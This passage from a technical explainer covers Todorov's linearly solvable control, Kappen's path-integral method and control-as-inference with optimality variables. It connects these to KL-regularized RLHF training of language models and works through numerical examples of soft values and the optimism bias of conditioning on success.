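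If ρ is too small, the steering cost makes the rounding give wrong results. If it is too large, the desirabilities become too small for the computer to represent. At ρ = 50, for example, a node fifteen steps away has a desirability of at most e⁻⁷⁵⁰, which double-precision arithmetic stores as zero. In 500 random trials at each of ten values of ρ between 25 and 70, Todorov found a comfortable range with neither kind of error.

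### Averages over uncontrolled paths

Substituting the equation for z into itself again and again, until every path has reached a goal state, gives

$$z(s_0)=\mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\exp\Big(-\sum_t q(s_t)\Big)\Big]$$

The average is over paths that the system follows under its passive dynamics, so we can estimate the optimal cost-to-go by letting the system run uncontrolled and adding up the costs along each path. At the junction, half of the uncontrolled paths cost 1 and half cost 2. The average of exp(−cost) is 0.5 × 0.368 + 0.5 × 0.135 = 0.252, and −log 0.252 is 1.38, as before. The ordinary average cost of those paths is 1.5, which is the robot's expected cost if it never steers.

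This is called the path-integral form, after a technique from quantum mechanics that sums over all the paths a particle might take. *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* (Kappen, 2005) had already used it for systems that move continuously. In these systems a particle drifts, random noise disturbs it, and the controller pushes it at a cost proportional to the square of the push. The Bellman equation is then a nonlinear differential equation. If the control-cost coefficient times the noise strength equals a constant λ, setting the cost-to-go equal to −λ·log ψ makes the equation linear in ψ. Each path then has weight exp(−cost/λ), so λ plays the role of β, and Kappen points out that the cost-to-go is a free energy with temperature λ. The best push at any moment is a weighted average of the random kicks at the start of the simulated paths, with the most weight on the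 paths with the lowest cost.

The quadratic cost here is a KL divergence. Over a short time h, the noise spreads the particle's possible positions into a bell curve, and a push u moves the centre of the curve without changing its shape. Todorov notes that the KL divergence between the curves with and without the push is h·u²/(2σ²), where σ is the size of the noise. Kappen's problems are thus a limiting case of Todorov's, in which the controller can shift the distribution but not reshape it.

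Sampling from the passive dynamics works badly when good outcomes are rare. Kappen's main example is a particle that must pass through one of two slits in a wall. Most uncontrolled particles hit the wall, and with 100,000 simulated paths the estimated cost-to-go was off by up to about 6. He then simulated paths aimed through the slits and corrected their weights for the aiming. With 100 paths per starting point, the largest error was around 0.1. Ziegler and colleagues had the same problem when they reweighted samples from GPT-2.

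The slit example also shows when control is worthwhile. With two narrow slits, the best policy while the wall is still far away is to steer between them and wait to see which one the noise brings the system closer to. The controller should commit to one slit only after a critical time that depends on the noise.

### Control as inference about trajectories

The formulas for u* and z combine into u*(s′|s) = e^(−q(s))·p(s′|s)·z(s′)/z(s). To get the probability of a whole path, multiply these factors along it. Every desirability in the middle appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they all cancel, and since the desirability of the final state is just exp(−q) there, what remains is

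$$P^*(s_1,\dots,s_T\,|\,s_0)=\frac{1}{z(s_0)}\;\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}p(s_{t+1}|s_t)\;\exp\Big(-\sum_{t=0}^{T}q(s_t)\Big)$$

The optimal distribution over paths has the same tilted form. The optimal probability of a path is its passive probability times the exponential of minus its cost, divided by a normalizer.

Todorov reads this as a Bayesian posterior. In statistics, smoothing means reconstructing a sequence of states from noisy measurements, such as a ship's course from radar readings. The prior describes how ships tend to move, and the likelihood measures how well each position fits the reading at that time. In the control problem, p is the prior on movements, and exp(−q) takes the place of the likelihood of what Todorov calls "some unspecified measurements". The same computation solves both problems, but exp(−q) is only what Fan calls a pseudo-likelihood.

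The link between control and estimation predates Kappen's and Todorov's work. In *Optimal control and nonlinear filtering for nondegenerate diffusion processes*, Fleming and Mitter (1982) studied filtering, which means estimating a system's current state from noisy measurements up to now. They showed that an exponential substitution turns the filtering equation into the Bellman equation of a control problem. Kappen traces the substitution to the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, and its first use in control to a 1978 paper by Fleming. According to Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, nobody used these results to solve control problems for decades.

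Sources differ on who did this first. Dvijotham and Todorov credit Kappen and Todorov, working independently. Patil's *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) places the first appearance of path-integral control in papers that Itami published in 2001 and 2003, which used a sampling algorithm from quantum mechanics. Dvijotham and Todorov also acknowledge that others had already used the identity behind Todorov's minimization to characterize the Bayesian posterior.

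Todorov had found a KL divergence within each step. In *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009) wrote the whole expected cost, from start to finish, as one KL divergence between the controlled distribution over paths and the passive distribution weighted by exp(−cost). The optimal distribution and the optimal cost, −log Z, then follow directly, without the Bellman equation. The result is the same, but this form makes control a standard inference problem on a graphical model, a network that records which variables depend directly on which others. Existing approximate inference methods for such networks can therefore be used for control.

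One of their examples is a game in which hunters move around a grid and can either catch a hare alone or join another hunter to catch a stag, which is worth five times as much. Without control, each hunter moves at random, and rewards depend only on where the hunters stand at the end. With two hunters and four moves on a five-by-five grid, the solution can be computed exactly. At λ = 10, where departing from the random walk is penalized heavily relative to the prize, each hunter goes for a hare. At λ = 0.1, they cooperate to catch the stag. With ten hunters on a grid of 400 squares, the joint state can take 400¹⁰ values, so exact computation is infeasible, but belief propagation, an approximate method, produced the same two patterns.

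### Writing text as a control problem

In the stag hunt, as in text generation, the payoff comes only at the end. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) models language generation as a Markov decision process in which the state is the text so far, including the prompt, and the action is the next token. The transition is deterministic because the new state is the old text with the chosen token appended.

Todorov's construction fits exactly because the transitions are deterministic. Each possible next token leads to a different next text, so a language model's distribution over next tokens is also a distribution over next states. Sampling from the base model π₀ is the passive dynamics, which is what happens without intervention. The trained model π corresponds to u.

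The costs match too. Because token probabilities multiply, the log of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) is the sum of the logs of the token ratios, so the KL divergence between whole responses is the expected sum of the KL divergences at each token. In the toy example, a model that always answers *bb* has a KL divergence of log(1/0.2) = 1.61 nats at the first token and log(1/0.05) = 3.00 at the second, which add up to the 4.61 nats computed earlier for the whole response. Dividing the objective by β and changing its sign gives a total cost made up of the per-token KL divergences and a final cost of −r(x,y)/β, with all other state costs zero.

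| Linearly solvable control | KL-regularized training of a language model |
|---|---|
| State s | Prompt and tokens so far |
| Passive dynamics p(s′\|s) | Base model's next-token distribution |
| Controlled dynamics u(s′\|s) | Trained model's next-token distribution |
| State cost q(s) | 0 until the response ends, then −r(x,y)/β |
| Path | Whole response |
| Desirability of the starting state | Z(x) |

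With these costs, the path-integral form gives the prompt's desirability as the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's responses, which is Z(x). Only one path through the states leads to each text, so each path corresponds to one response, and P* becomes π₀·exp(r/β)/Z(x), the tilted optimum.

A model can therefore sample from π* by writing from left to right. The reward depends on text that the model has not yet written when it chooses the first token, but the desirability of each partial text carries the needed information back to that choice. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (2024) recasts the RLHF objective as a process over tokens in this way, and *Collab* (2025) starts from the same kind of process to choose tokens during generation.

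Todorov's linear solver does not work for text generation because it needs a list of all the states, and there are far too many possible texts to list. The formula still applies, and one can estimate desirabilities by sampling or by training a network.

Two other results do carry over. Linearity lets a controller combine solutions. Dvijotham and Todorov show that if the exponential of minus a final cost is a weighted sum of such exponentials for several simpler costs, its desirability is the same weighted sum of theirs. For language models, this means that if exp(r/β) is a weighted sum of exp(r₁/β) and exp(r₂/β), the tilted optimum for r is a mixture of the optima for r₁ and r₂. Its mixing weights are the original ones, each multiplied by the corresponding Z and rescaled to sum to one. (Adding the rewards themselves is a different operation, and it does not give a mixture.)

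Todorov also solved the inverse problem, fourteen years before direct preference optimization. Given the passive dynamics and a record of an optimal controller's moves, he inferred the cost-to-go by minimizing a convex function, then computed the state costs from it. Direct preference optimization does much the same with human comparisons instead of recorded moves.

Dvijotham and Todorov describe another way to look at these problems, which suits text well. The dynamics are deterministic, the agent's choices are random, each action has its own penalty, and the agent receives an entropy bonus. For text, the KL divergence at each token is the average of −log π₀ over the model's choices, minus the entropy of those choices. The base model therefore sets a penalty for each token. A token with a base probability of one half has a penalty of 0.69, and one with a probability of one in a thousand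 has a penalty of 6.9. If the base model gave every token the same probability, the penalties would all be equal and, of the two terms, only the entropy bonus would affect the model's choices.

### Where the construction does not fit

In most control problems, the agent cannot freely set the probabilities of the next states. Dvijotham and Todorov describe the key restriction as a kind of interchangeability between control and noise, meaning that the controller can bring about exactly the outcomes that could happen by chance. A driver on an icy road can turn the wheel but cannot decide whether the tyres will grip. In Todorov's construction, the driver could make a skid less likely by accepting a KL penalty, so the resulting plan would rely on control over the tyres' grip that no driver has.

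In continuous problems, this restriction requires noise and control to act in the same directions. It also ties the control cost to the noise, so that the cost is high wherever the noise is small. Todorov calls the first requirement a "more significant limitation" than the KL cost, which he does not consider particularly restrictive. Kappen and colleagues make the related point that when the available actions and their costs are fixed in advance, there may be no passive dynamics for which those costs take the required form.

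Todorov approximates ordinary problems with linearly solvable ones. He chooses passive dynamics and state costs that give each original action its original cost, solves the resulting linear problem, and has the agent take the original action closest to the solution. He tested this on a machine with 100 levels of wear that deteriorates at random over 50 time steps, while its owner chooses one of ten levels of repair at each step. The approximate policy's cost was 0.9% above the optimum, against 64% for a random policy. He had no theoretical bound on the error, so this result is weak evidence of how well the approximation would do elsewhere.

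Discounting causes a different problem. Many reinforcement-learning problems multiply each cost by α for every step of delay, with α below one, so that distant costs count for less. The minimization at each step still has a closed form, and the optimal control is p·z^α, normalized. But Todorov's derivation shows that the equation for z becomes

$$z(s)=e^{-q(s)}\,G[z^{\alpha}](s)$$

which is not linear, because z is raised to a power inside the average. The cancellation along a path fails as well. Each intermediate state contributes z^α in one factor and 1/z in the next, and a leftover z^(α−1) remains at every step. The probability of a path is then no longer its passive probability times the exponential of minus its total cost. The RLHF objective has no discount, so the desirabilities cancel and the tilt on whole responses is exact.

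## Treating reward as evidence: optimality variables and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

Todorov compared exp(−q) to the likelihood of "some unspecified measurements". Other researchers have suggested that the measurement could be a yes/no variable at each step, which is "yes" when the step goes well. They set the probability of "yes" to the exponential of the reward. Choosing actions then becomes a problem of inferring what the agent probably did, given that every step went well. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) gives the standard derivation.

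### The optimality variable

Suppose an agent acts for T steps. At step t it is in state s_t, takes action a_t and receives a reward r(s_t,a_t). We measure rewards in units of β, so that β drops out of the formulas for now. The optimality variable O_t equals 1 with probability

$$p(O_t=1\,|\,s_t,a_t)=\exp\big(r(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

A reward of 0 makes success certain, a reward of −1 gives it a probability of 0.37, and a reward of −3 gives it a probability of 0.05. The name "optimality variable" is a little misleading, because even the best available action can be unlikely to count as optimal.

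The exponential is a modelling choice. *Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer* (2020) describes the probability as a hand-designed function that increases with the reward, and other increasing functions would also favour good actions. The exponential has the advantage that the probability that every step succeeds, which is the product of the separate probabilities, equals the exponential of the total reward.

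The agent also needs an action prior p(a|s), the probability of each action before anyone mentions success. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a whole trajectory τ, meaning the full sequence of states and actions, given that every O_t is 1:

$$p(\tau\,|\,O_{1:T}=1)=\frac{\Big[p(s_1)\prod_{t}p(a_t|s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)\Big]\exp\Big(\sum_{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big)}{p(O_{1:T}=1)}$$

The bracketed factor is the probability of the trajectory under the prior, so this is the exponential tilt again. If the environment is random, conditioning on success also changes the probabilities of events the agent does not control. The rest of the derivation therefore assumes a deterministic environment.

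Text generation meets that assumption, with the base model as the action prior. Every step before the last has a reward of 0, so its optimality variable is certain to be 1 and carries no information. One variable for the whole response is therefore enough, and the posterior over responses is π*.

Suppose a walker comes to a fork and then, on either side, to a second fork. The prior is uniform, so each of the four routes has probability 0.25. Both routes on the left have reward −1. On the right, one route has reward −0.8 and the other −3.

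| Route | Reward | Prior | exp(r) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, first path | −1 | 0.25 | 0.368 | 0.298 |
| Left, second path | −1 | 0.25 | 0.368 | 0.298 |
| Right, first path | −0.8 | 0.25 | 0.449 | 0.364 |
| Right, second path | −3 | 0.25 | 0.050 | 0.040 |

The most probable single route goes right, but the walker goes left 60% of the time because both routes on the left are fairly good. Inference therefore gives different answers depending on whether we want a plan or a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action at each state.

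### Passing messages backwards

Listing every route is impossible in a long problem. Message passing, a standard algorithm for chains of variables, reaches the same posterior one step at a time, working back from the end. The message m_t(s,a) is the probability that all steps from t onward succeed if the agent takes action a in state s. (Levine writes β for it, which would clash with the KL coefficient.) The message m_t(s) is the same probability before the agent has chosen an action:

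$$m_t(s,a)=\exp\big(r(s,a)\big)\,m_{t+1}(s'),\qquad m_t(s)=\sum_a p(a|s)\,m_t(s,a)$$

Here s′ is the next state, and the message after the last step is 1. If actions are choices of the next state and r = −q, then m_t(s) is Todorov's desirability.

Bayes' rule turns the messages into a policy. Given the current state, earlier successes give no information about the current action, so only the future ones matter:

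$$p(a\,|\,s,\,O_{t:T}=1)=\frac{p(a|s)\,m_t(s,a)}{m_t(s)}$$

For the walker, the message at the left fork is 0.368, and the message at the right fork is the average of 0.449 and 0.050, which is 0.250. The message at the start is the average of the two fork messages, 0.309. The probability of going left is therefore 0.5 × 0.368 / 0.309 = 0.60, which matches the table.

Taking logarithms makes the algorithm look like the Bellman equation. Write Q for log m_t(s,a) and V for log m_t(s). Then

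$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a p(a|s)\,e^{Q(s,a)},\qquad \pi(a|s)=p(a|s)\,e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$$

In ordinary reinforcement learning, Q is the total reward from taking action a and then acting as well as possible, and V is the maximum of Q over actions. Here a log of a sum of exponentials replaces the maximum, so people call V and Q soft values.

Levine uses a uniform prior and leaves out its constant, so his V is log Σ exp(Q). This is at least the largest Q and exceeds it by at most the log of the number of actions. At the right fork, the best Q is −0.8 and the soft value is −0.70, because the second path adds only about 0.10. At the left fork, the best Q is −1 and the soft value is −0.31, because having two equally good paths adds log 2. With ten times the rewards, the difference between −8 and −10 outweighs log 2, and the walker goes right 79% of the time.

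*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) writes the soft value with an explicit temperature τ, as τ·log Σ exp(Q/τ), which approaches the ordinary maximum as τ goes to zero. Economists already knew this function as McFadden's social surplus function, from the theory of how people choose among a fixed set of options. The Bradley–Terry model's probability of choosing one response over another is the posterior policy for a single step with two actions and a uniform prior.

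Some older algorithms use Boltzmann exploration, which computes values with the ordinary maximum and then chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q). Levine points out that this does not solve the same problem. In the example, the ordinary values are −1 for left and −0.8 for right, so Boltzmann exploration goes right 55% of the time. It randomizes at each fork but ignores how many good choices the next fork offers.

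### Why the reward must not be positive

If the reward r is positive, exp(r) exceeds one, which would make the probability that O = 0 negative. The usual fix, as in the first section, is to subtract the largest possible reward from every reward. Kobayashi and Yoshizawa (2021), in *Optimization Algorithm for Feedback and Feedforward Policies towards Robot Control*, write the probability that O = 1 as exp((r − c)/τ), where c is the maximum reward.

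This also means that the posterior is the distribution of responses that survive a random filter. In the two-token example from the first section, the largest reward is 4. Subtracting it from each reward gives success probabilities of 0.018 for aa, 0.050 for ab, 0.135 for ba and 1 for bb. If we draw responses from the base model and keep each one with its success probability, about 6% survive, and 17% of the survivors are bb, as under π*. Subtracting 5 instead of 4 would leave about 2% of the responses, in the same proportions.

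The discarded responses do depend on the constant. If we subtract 4, bb is never discarded, but if we subtract 5, it is discarded 63% of the time. Kobayashi and Yoshizawa train their robot controller to move towards the posterior given success and away from the posterior given failure, so they could not ignore the constant. They don't know its value for future rewards, and they remove it by multiplying their training objective by a factor that contains it.

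Levine calls the new reward exactly equivalent, which is true in his setting because every trajectory has T steps and loses the same amount. If trajectories differ in length, subtracting a positive constant at every step penalizes longer ones more. For example, if each step earns 1 point, a ten-step trajectory is worth 10 and a two-step trajectory 2, but after subtracting the maximum from each step, both are worth 0. Text generation avoids this problem when a single reward comes at the end. The remedy also requires a maximum reward, and a neural network that scores responses may have no stated upper bound, which matters for interpreting RLHF as inference.

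Levine notes that exp(r) can serve as a plain weight on each state and action instead of a probability. This removes the optimality variable and the limit on the reward, and the rest of the computation does not change. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2010), in *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control*, say that their version of the variable is also optional and that they kept it because it helped them develop the theory. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) instead treats the policy itself as the unknown quantity and uses the policy's expected return as an unnormalized log-probability, so it needs no invented observations. The optimality variable is therefore convenient, but the formula for π* does not depend on it.

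### A uniform prior gives an entropy bonus

The Gibbs variational principle applies to trajectories as it does to responses. The posterior is the policy that maximizes total reward minus the KL divergence from the prior, and the maximum is log p(O₁:T = 1). If the prior gives each of |A| actions the same probability, the KL divergence at each step is log |A| − H(π), where H(π) is the entropy of the agent's choice, just as it was log N minus the entropy for N equally likely responses. The constant log |A| does not affect which policy is best, so the agent maximizes

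$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+H\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\big)\Big]$$

This is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. *Control as Hybrid Inference* (Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) derives it this way from a prior of 1/|A|. In the walker's problem, the posterior policy has an average reward of −1.01 and an entropy of 1.22, which add up to a score of 0.21. Always taking the best route scores −0.80, and choosing at random scores −0.06.

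Many reinforcement-learning algorithms add an entropy term for a different reason, to stop the policy from settling on one action too early. Levine distinguishes this technique, which raises the entropy at the states the agent visits, from the maximum-entropy objective, which also leads the agent towards states where it will have more freedom to vary its actions. The walker's preference for the left fork is an example of the latter.

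The constant disappears only when every trajectory has the same number of steps. Otherwise the KL penalty includes a log |A| term for each additional step, which the entropy bonus lacks. For a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, this term is 10.8 nats per token. Without it, a maximum-entropy objective for text of unlimited length has no solution if rewards are bounded below, because the sum of exp(r) over infinitely many responses is infinite.

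With any other action prior, the penalty at each step is KL(π(·|s)‖p(·|s)), and if the prior is a base model, this gives the RLHF objective. In robotics, the prior can come from a planner. Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026), in *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors*, train a policy for simulated robots with a KL penalty for departing from a planner's actions. The planner tries out noisy action sequences in a learned model of the environment and weights them by the exponential of their negative cost, as in Kappen's path-integral method. With a penalty coefficient of zero, the policy ignores the planner, and with a very large one it copies the planner. Policies trained with intermediate coefficients learned faster and performed better in the end than those at either extreme.

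### Moving the prior into the reward

Levine remarks that assuming a uniform prior loses no generality, because the reward can absorb any other prior. Splitting the KL divergence into a penalty from the base model and an entropy bonus, as in the previous section, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r+\beta\log\pi_0\big]+\beta H(\pi)$$

So KL-regularized training with reward r is the same problem as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with reward r + β·log π₀. In the toy example with β = 1, the new rewards are −0.69 for aa, −0.20 for ab, 0.34 for ba and −0.61 for bb. Their exponentials are the weights from the table in the first section, so π* does not change.

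However, the combined reward is correct for only one value of β. Suppose someone computes it at β = 1, then halves the weight on entropy to make the policy greedier without recomputing the reward. The new policy answers ba 62% of the time and bb 9% of the time, whereas halving β with a separate prior would have raised bb to 69%. As the weight on entropy approaches zero, the policy with the stored reward always answers ba, although bb has the highest true reward. If the weight grows very large, that policy chooses evenly among the four responses, whereas the policy with a separate prior would return to the base model.

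Combining the reward with the base model's log-probability also hides whether a response scored low because people dislike it or because the base model rarely writes it. The Bayesian interpretation depends on this distinction, because the base model's probability is the prior and the reward is the evidence. A uniform prior over token sequences is also useless as a source of samples, since the rejection procedure above would need an astronomical number of attempts to produce sensible text if it drew random tokens instead of responses from the base model.

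### How the method developed

The idea of replacing a utility with a yes/no variable is much older than its use in machine learning. Rawlik and colleagues mention that other writers had connected it with von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 work. In reinforcement learning, early versions usually made the probability of success proportional to the reward rather than to its exponential.

In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) showed that a procedure Hinton had proposed in 1989 for one-shot decisions is a form of expectation-maximization, an algorithm that alternates between inferring hidden variables and adjusting a model to fit them. They used this to prove that, under certain conditions, the procedure raises the average reward even when it makes large changes to the policy.

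In 2003, Attias applied inference to planning over several steps. His method fixes a starting state, a goal state and the number of steps between them, then infers the most probable sequence of actions. Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, objected that one has to choose the number of steps arbitrarily and that the resulting plan does not maximize expected reward.

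They solved this by making the length random. An episode ends after T steps with probability (1 − γ)γᵀ, where γ is the discount factor, and can produce a reward only at its last step. The probability of that reward is then exactly (1 − γ) times the usual discounted return, so maximizing one maximizes the other. They tested the method on a maze of 100 by 100 squares, where each move had a 20% chance of going somewhere random. It needed fewer evaluations of the maze's transition probabilities than two standard planning algorithms did. They warned against reading much into this, because their method used the starting square, and one could adapt the other algorithms to do something similar.

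Toussaint and Storkey look for the policy that makes success most probable, whereas Levine's policy is the posterior given success. In the toy example with a maximum reward of 4, the policy that makes success most probable always answers bb, which succeeds every time. The posterior answers bb only 17% of the time, because it also depends on how probable each answer is under the base model. Only the posterior's objective includes an entropy bonus or a KL penalty.

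In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues used the exponential form to infer rewards from behaviour, a problem called inverse reinforcement learning. They assumed that the probability of a person taking a route rises exponentially with its reward, and looked for the rewards that made the observed routes most probable. Worse routes are then less likely but still possible, so the method can learn from people who do not always choose the best one. In Levine's terms, the data are trajectories in which every optimality variable is 1, and the reward function is unknown. The method must solve for the soft values again each time it adjusts the rewards. In 2010, Ziebart extended the theory to random environments, and Levine takes the term "maximum entropy reinforcement learning" from this line of work.

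Rawlik and colleagues, who published a conference paper on the approach in 2012, studied what happens when each solution becomes the prior for the next round. They proved that the expected cost never rises and conjectured that the policy converges to the best one. The toy example shows why this is plausible. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r) again, so the share of bb goes from 1% to 17%, then 69%, then 95%. After n rounds, the result is the tilted optimum for β/n. In Bayesian terms, the procedure counts the same evidence n times, which is wrong for computing a posterior but useful for maximizing reward. Levine describes many popular training algorithms in a similar way, because they limit the KL divergence between the new policy and the previous one at each update.

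Soft Q-learning, which Haarnoja and colleagues published in 2017, uses deep neural networks to learn the soft values. Ordinary Q-learning trains a network to predict r plus the largest Q at the next state, and soft Q-learning replaces the largest Q with log Σ exp(Q). In one experiment, the reward depended only on a four-legged robot's speed. Ordinary reinforcement learning would train the robot to run in one arbitrary direction, but the optimal maximum-entropy policy runs in all directions equally often, which makes it a better starting point for learning a specific task later.

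The distribution exp(Q − V) is hard to sample from when actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints. Soft actor-critic (2018) therefore trains a separate policy network to approximate it, alongside networks that estimate the values. Levine credits such algorithms with more stable training and better exploration. Tschantz and colleagues used soft actor-critic to propose actions that a planner then refined. On a simulated running robot, the combination did better than either method alone, though they offered this single benchmark only as a proof of principle.

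## Why conditioning on success is over-optimistic when outcomes are random

The walker's posterior policy was sensible because each route led to a known place. When chance also affects the result, conditioning on success changes the probabilities of both the agent's actions and the chance events. The resulting policy has an optimism bias, choosing risky actions as if the agent could also choose to be lucky.

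### A safe action and a risky one

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions, and the prior gives each a probability of one half. The safe action always pays 1. The risky action pays 4 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise, so it pays −0.5 on average. With β = 1, conditioning on success multiplies the probability of each combination of action and outcome by exp(r):

| Action and outcome | Prior probability | r | exp(r) | Weight | Probability given success |
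|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.50 | 1 | 2.718 | 1.359 | 0.319 |
| Risky, pays off | 0.05 | 4 | 54.598 | 2.730 | 0.642 |
| Risky, fails | 0.45 | −1 | 0.368 | 0.166 | 0.039 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | | 4.255 | 1.000 |

The posterior policy takes the risky action 68% of the time. Given that action, the posterior probability of a payoff is 94%, although the real probability is 10%. The average reward in the last column is 2.85, but an agent that follows this policy gets an average reward of −0.02. Choosing at random would do better, with an average of 0.25.

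The random filter from the previous section shows where the error comes from. Subtracting 4 from each reward gives success probabilities of 0.050 for the safe action, 1 for a risky action that pays off and 0.007 for one that fails. Of 1,000 attempts, half with each action, the filter keeps about 25 safe ones, all 50 risky ones that pay off and about 3 of the 450 that fail. Risky attempts therefore make up about 53 of the 78 that remain, but this is not a good reason to take the risk, just as the fact that every lottery winner bought a ticket is not a good reason to buy one.

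In longer problems, the error enters through the backup, the step that passes values from later states to earlier ones. The probability that all later steps succeed is now an average over the possible next states, so taking logarithms gives

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\log \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p(\cdot|s,a)}\big[e^{V(s')}\big]$$

If only one next state is possible, the logarithm and the exponential cancel and the formula reduces to the usual one. Otherwise, as Levine explains, a single next state with a very high value can dominate the average, even when other outcomes are likely and very bad. For the risky action, the formula gives log(0.1·e⁴ + 0.9·e⁻¹) = 1.76, which is higher than the safe action's 1.

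The same average of exponentials is correct in Todorov's control problems because the controller there can change the probabilities of the next states, subject to a penalty.

### The same formula as a taste for risk

For general β, the value of a random reward under exact conditioning is β·log E[exp(r/β)]. Economists call this a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed payoff that someone would accept in place of a gamble. O'Donoghue (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, explains that the exponential is the only utility function, apart from a linear one, for which the certainty equivalent of a sum of independent payoffs equals the sum of their certainty equivalents. A Bellman equation needs this property to split the value of a state into an immediate reward and the value of what follows.

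Control theorists have studied such formulas under the name risk-sensitive control. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, write the objective for a random cost c as log E[exp(αc)]/α. To a first approximation, this is the average cost plus α/2 times the variance. A positive α makes the controller avoid variance, a negative α makes it seek variance, and α near zero gives the ordinary average. Conditioning on success corresponds to α = −1/β, so it is always risk-seeking and adds a bonus of approximately the variance of the reward divided by 2β.

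The bias therefore grows as β falls. In the example, conditioning favors the safe action when β is above about 1.47 and the risky action when β is below that. As β approaches zero, the posterior probability of the risky action approaches 1, because 4 is the highest reward that can occur, and the agent loses half a point per attempt on average. A very small KL coefficient should instead give nearly pure reward maximization, which means choosing the safe action almost every time.

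Dvijotham and Todorov also describe the risk-seeking case as a cooperative game. One player proposes probabilities for the next state, and a second player, who also wants low costs, changes them and incurs a KL penalty for the change. In the example, the second player raises the chance of a payoff from 10% to 94%. This raises the average reward of the risky action to 3.71, with a KL penalty of 1.96 nats, and the difference is the 1.76 computed above. Levine similarly describes the flaw as an assumption that the agent can control its environment to a limited degree.

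### Fixing the dynamics

Levine's repair removes the second player. By the Gibbs variational principle, the posterior over trajectories is the distribution q that maximizes total reward minus KL(q‖p), where p is the prior over trajectories. For a given starting state, that divergence splits into one part for the agent's actions and one for the environment's responses:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_q\sum_t\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(a_t|s_t)\,\|\,p(a_t|s_t)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)\,\|\,p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

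The exact posterior changes both parts. Levine instead requires q to use the environment's true transition probabilities, so the second part is zero and only the policy π(a|s) can vary. This leaves the KL-regularized objective:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\sum_t\Big[r(s_t,a_t)-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,p(\cdot|s_t)\big)\Big]$$

We can solve this backwards from the last step. At the last step, the agent maximizes its reward minus a KL penalty, so the best policy is the usual tilt and its score is V(s) = log Σ p(a|s)·exp(r(s,a)). One step earlier, the agent knows that each next state is worth V(s′), but it cannot change how likely each one is. It therefore earns the plain average of V(s′), and the same argument applies again:

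$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big]$$

V and the policy follow from Q as in the previous section, so the log of summed exponentials now covers only the actions, which the agent chooses. In the example, the risky action has a value of −0.5 and the safe one a value of 1, so the best policy takes the risky action 18% of the time. Its average reward is 0.73, and subtracting a penalty of 0.22 gives a score of 0.51. The policy from exact conditioning scores −0.09 on the same objective.

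Levine shows that this procedure is structured variational inference, which approximates a distribution by the closest member of a restricted family. Here the family contains every trajectory distribution that a policy could produce in the real environment. Because of this restriction, the result is no longer the exact posterior. In the example, the log evidence is log 4.255 = 1.45, and the best achievable score is 0.94 lower. Training cannot close this gap, because it is the KL divergence between the best policy's trajectory distribution and a posterior in which the risky action usually succeeds.

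The tilt on whole trajectories changes as well. Multiplying the policy's probabilities along a trajectory, and dividing by the prior's, gives

$$\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{p(a_t|s_t)}=\exp\Big(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)-V(s_1)+\sum_t\big(\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1})]-V(s_{t+1})\big)\Big)$$

The last sum cancels the effect of luck by comparing the expected value of each next state with the value of the state that actually occurred. The best policy therefore multiplies the prior probability of the risky action by 0.36, whether the reward turns out to be 4 or −1. In a deterministic environment the last sum is zero, and the trajectory's probability is again its prior probability times the exponential of its total reward, divided by a normalizer.

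The exponential also contributes to the bias. Toussaint and Storkey instead made the probability of success proportional to the reward, and averaging rewards is risk-neutral. If we rescale the example's rewards to run from 0 to 1, the safe action succeeds with probability 0.4 and the risky one with probability 0.1, so conditioning on success picks the risky action only 20% of the time. Conditioning still gives a false picture of the outcome, since the risky action succeeds only when it pays 4, but this no longer distorts the choice of action. However, the optimum is no longer an exponential tilt.

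### Not knowing the environment

So far the agent has known the odds, but in most reinforcement learning it has to learn them. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) argue in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* that the optimality-variable framework handles this badly. Statisticians distinguish the randomness of a process from ignorance about it. With the biased coin in O'Donoghue's earlier paper, for example, more flips reveal the bias more precisely, but each flip remains as random as before.

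In the 2020 paper's example, an agent repeatedly picks one of N actions. The first always gives a reward of 1, and the third onward give slightly less. The second gives either +2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent does not know which. The sensible plan is to try the second action once, then keep it if it gives +2 and switch to the first action if it doesn't. Compared with always taking the best action, this plan loses 3 points at worst, and 1.5 on average if both possibilities are equally likely.

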